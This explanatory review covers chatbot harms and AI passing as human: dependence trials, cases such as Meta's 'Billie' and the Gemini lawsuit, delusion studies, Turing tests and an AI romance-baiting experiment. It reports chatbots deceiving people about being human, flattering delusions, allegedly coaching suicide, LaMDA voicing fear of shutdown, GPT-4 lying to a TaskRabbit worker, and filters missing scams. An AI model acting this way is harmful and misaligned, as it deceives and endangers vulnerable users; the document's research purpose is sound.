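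The conflict with Kirk and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because the text chatbot was arguably warmer than either voice version. Automated classifiers rated 47% of its replies as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, and people revealed more about themselves in text. Giving a chatbot a human-sounding voice is also a different change from making it seek a relationship with the user.

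Adjusting for time also complicates the comparison. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text for 4.4. If the voice led people to talk longer, and talking longer makes them dependent, then holding time constant leaves out part of the voice's effect.

The trials' results on personal conversation also seem to conflict, but the trials used different comparison groups and measured different outcomes. In the ChatGPT trial, people with personal topics were slightly less dependent than people with a free choice of topic, whereas emotional topics increased reliance in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. People with a free choice may still choose something personal, and a person can follow a chatbot's advice without feeling distressed when it is unavailable.

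Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, as were those who saw it as a friend. The researchers measured trust only once, in the final questionnaire, so they could not tell whether trust led to dependence, dependence led people to express trust, or some people were inclined to both. All the differences in this trial were small, and most participants had little emotional dependence to begin with. The average score after the first week was 1.45 out of 5.

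### Memory, self-disclosure and constant availability

Memory is central to the theory of Morrin and colleagues. They argue that a chatbot that remembers can return to a person's ideas and develop them, and that its replies gradually come to match the person's way of thinking. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, half of the chatbots received summaries of the person's earlier conversations and instructions to use them. People noticed, rating the memory of these chatbots at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. Memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points, but it did not make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had no effect on wellbeing.

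Warmth may partly substitute for memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised than the others rated theirs. The trial is also a limited test of the theory, because 20 short conversations give a chatbot much less to remember than a year of daily use.

Self-disclosure by either side could build trust. A chatbot may talk about its supposed feelings and past, or a person may confide in it and feel closer as a result. The steering vector combined the chatbot's self-disclosure with humour, simulated emotion and other traits, so nobody can tell from the trial what self-disclosure contributed. People were fairly comfortable sharing personal thoughts with every version of the chatbot, averaging 68 out of 100. Fang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT disclosed about as much as its users did in text, but not in voice.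 They suggest that this mirroring might explain the greater dependence among text users, though they did not vary the mirroring separately.

Constant availability is harder to study, because everyone in an ordinary trial can use the chatbot at any hour. Morrin and colleagues describe the chatbot as a partner that always responds, rarely ends the conversation and affirms people predictably. They suspect that this makes beliefs harden faster in people who are already vulnerable. In some clinical cases, a person used a chatbot heavily, often at night, before their convictions grew stronger. But Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that someone who is becoming delusional may turn to a chatbot because the world has begun to seem frightening, in which case the heavy use would be a symptom.

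The ChatGPT trial's findings on time spent with the chatbot have the same uncertainty. People who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But people chose how long to talk, and a bad month could have increased both their loneliness and their use. A trial that randomly limited some people's access, for example by switching the chatbot off at night, would give better evidence.

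## What have people done because a chatbot they trusted encouraged it?

After conversations with chatbots, people have set out to meet one in person, found a lawyer for one, ended relationships and, in a few cases, killed themselves. The people in the cases below knew they were talking to an AI, or had used a chatbot labeled as one. In some cases the chatbot's messages plainly shaped what the person did, but it is much harder to show that the person would have been well without them.

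### A Google engineer and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer at Google, began chatting with the company's language model LaMDA in autumn 2021, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Google engineer put on leave* (2022). By June 2022 he had told the Washington Post that it was conscious. He had also argued this inside Google, using transcripts of nine conversations. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that in one of them the chatbot described itself as a person, discussed its rights and expressed a fear of being turned off.

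Lemoine published transcripts, spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee about Google's treatment of LaMDA, and put the chatbot in touch with a lawyer. Google placed him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality and said there was no evidence for his claim that LaMDA was sentient. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that other experts also rejected the claim.

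Google said Lemoine had tried to hire a lawyer. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), Lemoine says LaMDA asked him to find an attorney and he only made the introduction. Even if he is right, the request would be weak evidence that LaMDA wanted anything. Language models continue the conversation they are in, and a long discussion of a chatbot's rights could easily lead to a request for a lawyer. Lemoine worked on such systems for a living, so technical knowledge doesn't reliably protect people from this kind of influence.

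### An invitation to New York

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, packed a bag to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot he had met on Facebook Messenger and took for a real woman. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with Wongbandue's family and a transcript of the conversations.

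The whole transcript is about a thousand words long, so the chatbot influenced Wongbandue without months of companionship. He began by calling the chatbot, Billie, his sister and saying she should visit him. The chatbot flirted, said it had feelings for him and proposed a meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether she was real, it assured him she was, then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

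A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name. Her picture had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening. His wife hid his phone, his daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and the police could only persuade him to carry a tracking device. He fell while hurrying to the station in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

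The chatbot's part in the journey is unusually clear because its messages gave him the address and promised that a woman would be waiting. The fall was an accident, and a man in better health might have noticed the label or doubted the address. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Meta declined to comment on his death. Its internal rules placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings, and four months after he died a Reuters reporter found Billie still doing both.

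### The Gavalas lawsuit

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025, according to BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot*. He died by suicide on 2 October. His father sued Google in a federal court in California the following March, Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot's Alleged Role in Man's Suicide* reports. The account below of his conversations with Gemini is based on allegations in the family's complaint.

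Gavalas's family claims that the chatbot's tone changed after he started using Gemini Live, the voice version. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* says Gemini allegedly adopted a persona he had not asked for, called him "husband" and "king", and spoke as though it were deflecting asteroids from the Earth. According to the Miami Herald, Gavalas paid $250 a month for the premium service. Fortune (2026) reports that he came to believe his "AI wife" was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport.

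The complaint alleges that on 29 September he went to a storage centre near the airport on the chatbot's instructions. He wore tactical gear and carried knives, and he expected to intercept a truck transporting a humanoid robot. The truck never appeared, according to the news station WTOP. The family alleges that the chatbot then coached him towards suicide, and that he died believing he would join it in the metaverse. They claim that Google's systems had flagged his account 38 times for sensitive queries and that no employee reviewed the conversations.

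If the complaint quotes the conversations accurately, Gemini gave Gavalas a specific mission, much as Billie gave Wongbandue an address. That would be strong evidence that it influenced his trip to the airport. To judge its part in his death, a court would also need to know about his mental health before August, other events in his life, and whether Gemini ever tried to correct him or send him for help.

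### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily brought the old model back for paying customers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as "cold" and "soulless".

It is less clear that the chatbot encouraged what people did here. The published analyses of the protest don't establish that GPT-4o asked users to campaign for it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That could happen without the model having any such aim, if people defend what they have become attached to. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at losing the chatbot rose over four weeks.

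*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) compares the GPT-4o protest with an earlier one over Replika, a companion app. When the company removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users reacted as though their companion had died. But grief was only part of the GPT-4o campaign. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% described experiences with the model, including creative work, practical help and companionship, and 11% concerned collective action. Users also complained about short notice and replacements that weren't ready, as customers of any product might.

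### Inside delusional conversations

It is hard to tell from individual cases whether they have anything in common. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 28 labels, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them to every message.

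Chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, for example by treating a remark as a business idea worth billions, and implied that they were sentient in 21%. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and some devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot between sessions. One user started out using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a living version of a character.

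The chatbots were inconsistent when people were in danger. Moore and colleagues manually checked 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. For 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper gives two conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged the user, 17% and 33%. One of the 19 people in the study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

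These percentages describe people the researchers chose because things had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. They did not apply the same labels to ordinary users' conversations for comparison, so the chatbots may have flattered these people no more than they flatter everyone else. Gemini's labels also agreed only moderately with human readers' labels, and very poorly on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

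In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. About half came from the affected people and the rest from relatives, partners, friends or others. Clinicians read each account and judged that 102 described delusions. Nearly half of those involved a belief that the AI was conscious.

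| Reported in the 185 accounts | Share |
|---|---|
| Social isolation | 56.8% |
| Relationship breakdown | 33.0% |
| Job loss | 16.8% |
| Harm to others | 5 accounts |
| Death by suicide | 4 accounts |

Nobody verified the accounts, which came from people who had written to the group to report harm. Isolation was 54 percentage points more common in accounts by relatives and others than in accounts by the affected people. Relatives may notice withdrawal that the affected person does not see, or they may write only about the worst cases.

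### How often does it happen?

A sample of people who report harm can't show how common harm is. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues instead studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for what it calls disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

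To protect privacy, language models analyzed the conversations. A small model first removed conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical requests, or in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

A conversation was rated severe for distorting reality if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. This counted only as potential disempowerment, because the user might not have believed the reply. If the potential was at least moderate, the model also checked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

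| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

People in the last of these groups had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." People who had adopted distorted beliefs cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships and prepared public announcements, and most expressed no regret.

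About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Because software development made up about 40% of all use, the overall rates understate the risk for someone who mainly uses Claude to discuss her marriage.

These rates are rough. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. Because severe cases are rare, even a small error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 5,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about a quarter of the 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, because the classifier assessed each conversation separately and missed anyone who acted on Claude's advice and never mentioned it again.

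The share of conversations that are alarming can also differ from the share of people who have them. The 19 users in the chat-log study had about 250 conversations each, so one person in difficulty could produce many alarming ones. OpenAI counted people instead, and estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health emergency in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Among 800 million people, some would be having such an emergency in any week, whether or not they used a chatbot.

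Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when people showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, and those signs often included regret. People may therefore approve of conversations that mislead them, which makes it riskier to train chatbots on users' ratings.

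The researchers tested a model like those Anthropic uses to score replies during training. They wrote prompts designed to bring out disempowering replies, and found that choosing the replies the model scored highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

### Which came first?

When someone becomes delusional while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the delusion, made an existing one worse, or played no part in it. Prior illness is one reason it is hard to tell which. Among people who wrote to the Human Line Project about themselves, 55% reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 8% a psychotic disorder. Relatives and others reported an earlier diagnosis in only 9% of their accounts, but their form had no question about it.

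Isolation and heavy use may also be symptoms rather than causes. In the same accounts, companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, so some people may have been lonely beforehand. Moore and colleagues found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, but people who were already deeply involved may also have been more likely to express it.

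Transcripts show the order of events, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose 100 people in a city would develop delusions this year with or without chatbots, and 60 of them discuss their ideas with one. If chatbots cause another 20 cases, there will be 80 disturbing transcripts, and reading them won't reveal which 20 people would otherwise have stayed well.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) compared two statistical models of how delusional statements spread through conversations. The model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the transcripts far better than the one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This is some evidence that chatbots do more than echo users, but it is a correlation. An illness that grew worse during the conversation could also make both sides' messages more delusional.

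Psychiatrists disagree about how to interpret these cases. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. By 2025, after hearing from many users and relatives, he thought he was probably right and called for systematic research. The proposed mechanism is plausible because delusions are beliefs that resist contrary evidence, and other people normally supply some of that evidence by disagreeing. Moore and colleagues cite cognitive models of psychosis in which an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion if it receives uncritical approval.

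Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, reported treating 12 patients in 2025 whose psychosis-like symptoms were tied to long chatbot use. Most were young adults with underlying vulnerabilities. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part. Clinical records like these depend less on press attention, but they don't show how the same patients would have fared without chatbots.

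A more sceptical view is that chatbots supply new content for an old illness. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time. A study from 1919 described patients who believed a machine was influencing them, in some cases through invisible wires attached to the bed. On this view, a person becoming ill today may fix on a chatbot in the same way, and would have fixed on something else without it. Several psychiatrists also object to the term "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis, because most reports describe delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that are also features of psychosis.

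Unlike the machine of 1919, a chatbot can answer, so it can agree with a delusion and add to it. This makes it more plausible that chatbots worsen an existing illness than that they cause one in a healthy person. The accounts sent to the Human Line Project can't settle whether chatbots make healthy people ill. Raters suspected a first episode of mental illness in 45% of the accounts, but they agreed poorly on this judgement.

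If chatbots only supply the content of delusions, the number of people falling ill should stay about the same as more people use chatbots. If chatbots cause illness, that number should rise, perhaps most sharply when a model becomes more agreeable. Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harms with dates in their accounts began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained memory across conversations.

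However, only 86 accounts gave a date, chatbot use was growing anyway, and the survey opened in August 2025, when events from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds. Signs of disempowerment also rose sharply around June 2025 in conversations that Claude users rated. A different company makes Claude, so changes to ChatGPT can't fully explain both increases.

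## Do people help AI systems that they take for human?

People help AI systems that they take for human, at least in small ways. In a week-long experiment, 46% of participants tried an app when an AI posing as a person asked them to. In 2023 a freelance worker solved puzzles for GPT-4 after it denied being a robot. Retellings have exaggerated both results. Much stronger evidence shows that people often can't recognise an AI in a text conversation, even when they are looking for one.

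### Can people tell?

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his "imitation game" to replace the question of whether machines can think. *Who are you?* (2026) describes the original rules. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden man and woman, and the man pretends to be the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that researchers now usually call the Turing test, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

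*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that a language model had passed this three-party test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gave the full results and added longer games. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and had up to five minutes to question both. The AI systems replied after a short delay so their speed would not reveal which witness was the AI.

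The win rate in the table is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human. Someone who guessed would pick the AI system half the time, so a win rate of 50% means that people could not tell it from the human.

| AI system | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
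| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The test included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's therapist program from the 1960s, to check whether interrogators were trying to identify the human. If they had all been guessing, they would have picked ELIZA as the human in about half its games too. Some of the people it fooled picked it because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

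All the language models had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Some also had instructions to act like a young, introverted person who used slang and knew internet culture, and this persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. That fits the results of Salvi and colleagues' debates, where participants usually recognised GPT-4 as an AI.

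Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. Their results therefore show what a model can do with good instructions, not how human an ordinary chatbot seems. The results are still relevant to fraud, because fraudsters can also test different instructions.

An AI system may seem more human than a real person because interrogators can only compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems write. A model that plays a slangy teenager may fit their idea of a person better than someone who answers politely in full sentences. According to *Who are you?*, interrogators in an earlier test, who talked to one witness at a time, judged real people to be human only 66% of the time. The human witnesses in the newer test also had no character to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that these witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had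 been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

Most interrogators asked questions that a language model can answer easily. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings and experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. But few people tried either, and those who did may already have been better at spotting AI.

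Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted who would pick the right witness. The students did somewhat better than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but they still mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in more than two-thirds of games.

### Longer conversations

Because five minutes is a short time to judge a stranger, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific workers and a fixed time of 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Participants still could not reliably tell GPT-5 or Llama from a human.

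The drop from 73% for GPT-4.5 to 59% for GPT-5 may be due to the change of model rather than the extra time. Llama allows a fairer comparison because it played games of both lengths. Among Prolific workers, it won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute ones, a difference that could be due to chance with about 150 games of each kind. A longer conversation may help people a little, but ten extra minutes were not enough for them to reliably tell the AI from a human.

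In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran still longer games, of 30 to 100 minutes, in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. In earlier games of this kind, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

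In each game, a judge typed questions and saw two answers at once, one from a person and one from ChatGPT. The researchers gave ChatGPT the description of the game that the human players had received and asked it to write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's.

Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose ChatGPT and three were undecided. The researchers summarise such results with an identification ratio:

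identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ all judgements = (17 − 16) ÷ 36 ≈ 0.03

A ratio of 1 would mean that every judge was right, and guessing would produce a ratio of 0. Because there were so few games, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.3 to 0.36. At the upper end, 68% of judges would be right and 32% wrong, so Finns may be moderately good at this even though the test didn't show it. The test also had no weak opponent like ELIZA to confirm that the judges could spot a poor imitation.

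The Finnish result weakens one reassuring interpretation of the American one. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have worked this out on its own, perhaps because it is a newer model than GPT-4.5.

Finnish judges based about a third of their judgements on slang, grammar or typing errors, and these judgements were wrong much more often than right, with an identification ratio of −0.35. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but ChatGPT could write it too. Judgements based on memories, tastes and feelings did slightly better than chance, with a ratio of 0.14. Those based on the known weaknesses of language models did best, at 0.29, though there were only 24 of them.

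### Voices and familiar people

AI systems pass for human less easily when they speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the most convincing system for a person 38% of the time in English, and human speakers 87% of the time. In Chinese, the figures were 37% and 70%. The systems included GPT-4o and others from around 2025, so newer ones may do better.

It also seems harder for an AI system to pass as someone the judge knows than as a stranger. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) tested language models that used one person's data to answer messages as that person would. Five strangers often preferred the AI's replies to the person's own, but seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. With so few judges, the numbers mean little, but the difference makes sense. A chatbot could much more easily pose as an adviser whom a bank's customer has never met than as her sister.

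Everyone in a Turing test knows there is an AI to find. People who receive a friendly message from a stranger usually have no such warning and may not think to check whether an AI sent it.

### A week on WhatsApp

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which a stranger spends weeks or months winning someone's affection and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers wanted to know whether an AI could do the long middle part of the fraud, building trust, with people who didn't expect to be talking to an AI.

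The researchers recruited volunteers for what they called a study of how people form relationships online. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI, but participants believed both were human. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the conversations stayed platonic. The researchers monitored them for signs of distress and told everyone the truth at the end. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished.

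Participants would have recognized an ordinary chatbot, because it answers instantly, writes long and perfect paragraphs, and never starts a conversation. The researchers therefore built a system around Claude 3.7 Sonnet that gave the model a personal history and a memory of earlier days. The system broke up replies, added small errors, waited before answering, went offline at night, and sent a message if the participant had been silent for a long time.

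The human partners came from the first author's university and had six hours of training in the methods of real fraudsters. They and the AI followed similar week-long plans, which moved from light topics towards more personal ones.

At the end, participants filled in questionnaires about each partner. They trusted the AI more overall (P = 0.007). If people really trusted both partners equally, a difference at least this large would turn up in about seven of 1,000 such experiments. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (P = 0.004). The AI also scored higher on whether the partner would keep promises, but that difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.076).

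The AI also received 70% to 80% of participants' messages. Gressel and colleagues think people saw it as an attentive listener. It could also talk for as long as the participant wanted, whereas the human partners were talking to participants as part of their jobs.

### What 46% against 18% can show

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to download and try a harmless mobile app, which stood in for the fake investment platform that a fraudster would recommend. According to Gressel and colleagues, 46% of participants complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's.

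With 22 participants, those percentages correspond to about 10 people for the AI and 4 for the human. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 27% to 65% and 7% to 39%. But every participant received both requests, so the comparison depends on the people who agreed to only one. The paper reports the difference as significant but doesn't give a test or the number of people who agreed to both. Whether the difference is significant under a standard exact test depends on that number.

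| People who agreed to both requests | Agreed only to the AI's | Agreed only to the human's | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference passes the usual 0.05 threshold only if everyone who did as the human asked also did as the AI asked.

The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app. Two days earlier, the AI had also mentioned that it was helping a friend improve the app, so participants could see trying it as a favour. Some people may have preferred that app or found the favour a better reason to try it.

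Participants had reason to think both requests were safe, because the researchers had told them in the instructions that their partners would introduce themselves as part of the study team. Installing an app for a researcher in a university study takes much less trust than sending savings to a stranger, and the researchers say their figures do not predict financial losses.

The experiment is still evidence that an AI can pass as human for a week with people who don't suspect it, and that some of those people will do it a small favour. It can't show that AI systems are better at this than criminals, because no criminals took part. Gressel and colleagues point out that the human partners in their study lacked the months of practice and the desperation of people working under threat. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) nevertheless calls the result "direct empirical evidence" that AI already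 outperforms human operators.

When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. The researchers put this down to hindsight, since people may reinterpret small oddities once they know to look for them. During the week, some participants briefly wondered whether that partner was an AI, often because it knew so much, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations. One said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

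Hindsight may be only part of the explanation. If people had learned nothing useful during the week, about 11 of the 22 would have guessed right by chance. They evidently had enough information to tell the partners apart but did not use it until somebody told them there was an AI to find. In the Turing tests, people were suspicious from the start but had much less information. People could therefore be better at spotting an AI after a week of messages than after 15 minutes, if they had a reason to be suspicious.

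### Inside the scam compounds

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, and five scam victims. Most of the workers were trafficking survivors whom crime syndicates had forced to write to strangers from guarded compounds. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. For safety, the researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews. They found people mainly through charities and survivor networks, so the sample may not represent the whole industry.

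The workers described a strict division of labour. Low-level staff contact strangers, discard anyone who seems poor or sceptical, and spend weeks building trust with the rest. Senior staff then take over and extract the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff worked on the first two stages, contact and trust-building. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the share of "scam labor" that companies could readily automate, but it comes from that division alone.

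AI is already part of this work. Starting in late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about it, and all said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate messages, adjust the tone and draft replies from the chat history. One survivor who spoke no English said it could write in different emotional tones. The worker then copied the text into the conversation.

Many victims are therefore in a situation that the WhatsApp experiment did not test. They correctly believe that a person is sending the messages, but a language model may have written much of what makes them feel cared for. With the model's help, the syndicate no longer needs staff who speak the victim's language.

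None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the model. Syndicates also wanted their most skilled people to handle the final stage. AI models have been getting cheaper, so the cost obstacle may not last, and Gressel and colleagues think full automation is likely.

### Denials and filters

Someone who suspects they are talking to an AI might ask. Gressel and colleagues tested how well this works by giving GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the instructions for their WhatsApp persona. They then asked each model five direct questions about whether it was an AI, 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the model was an AI.

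The models had been instructed to stay in character, so the test doesn't show that they would deny being AI without that instruction. But it does show that asking a model whether it is an AI is useless when someone has set it up to lie, and that one sentence in the instructions was enough to override the developers' training on disclosure.

The researchers also tested three automatic filters that companies offer to detect harmful content. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, and experts on these scams reviewed a sample for realism. The conversations covered only the stages before anyone asks for money.

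| Filter | Flagged romance-baiting conversations | Flagged tax scams |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 2.0% | 97.6% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Perspective (Google) | 1.6% | 0% |

The researchers read the romance-baiting conversations that the filters had flagged and found that every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's filter, for example, had classified a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. By this count, the filters detected none of the scams.

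That result is due as much to the kind of scam as to the filters. OpenAI's and Google's tools look for things like abuse, and they also missed the tax scams. Llama Guard could recognise a tax scam because the fraudster makes threats and demands. But in the early weeks of a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster asks how the victim slept and whether she has eaten. A human moderator who saw only one of these messages would probably let it through too.

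### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known story of a person unknowingly helping an AI dates from before GPT-4's release in March 2023. OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could acquire resources and act on its own. In one test, GPT-4 had to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. It got a person to help through TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

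Boing Boing's *GPT 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) reproduces part of the exchange. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4, which the evaluators had asked to reason out loud, reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

Retellings often leave out how much the evaluators did. The centre's own record and a critical essay, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, let readers distinguish the evaluators' actions from the model's.

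| Part of the episode | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| TaskRabbit account, false name, email address and phone number | The evaluators |
| Debit card with $250 | The evaluators |
| Typing, clicking and taking screenshots | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| Plan to have a worker open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service and share the login details | GPT-4 |
| Going back to the worker when more CAPTCHAs appeared | GPT-4, after a push from the evaluators, according to the essay |
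| Hiding that it was a robot, and the excuse | GPT-4 |

The false name, Mary Brown, misled the worker about the customer before GPT-4 told any lie of its own. Telling the model that it had a TaskRabbit account also steered it towards hiring someone.

The attempt failed. According to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, the worker sent solutions to the CAPTCHAs, but the page timed out before GPT-4 could log in. The essay defends GPT-4 and argues that a fair evaluator would have restarted the test when the model lost track of what it could do.

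The headline about "subcontractors" is therefore misleading. Boing Boing also presents the model as wanting to get into the website, when researchers had given it the task. The record supports the narrower claim that a 2023 model could plan to use a person for something it could not do itself, and could invent a lie when the person asked an awkward question. One run with one worker can't show how often models would do this, or whether they would do it without researchers steering them.

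### Does the mistake matter?

Neither the TaskRabbit episode nor the WhatsApp experiment shows that people helped *because* they thought the AI was human. The TaskRabbit worker was paid and only jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot, so the worker might have solved the same puzzles for a customer who admitted to being a robot. To find out, researchers could post the same paid tasks many times and tell a random half of the workers that the customer was an AI. The WhatsApp experiment could have included a third partner that was openly an AI.

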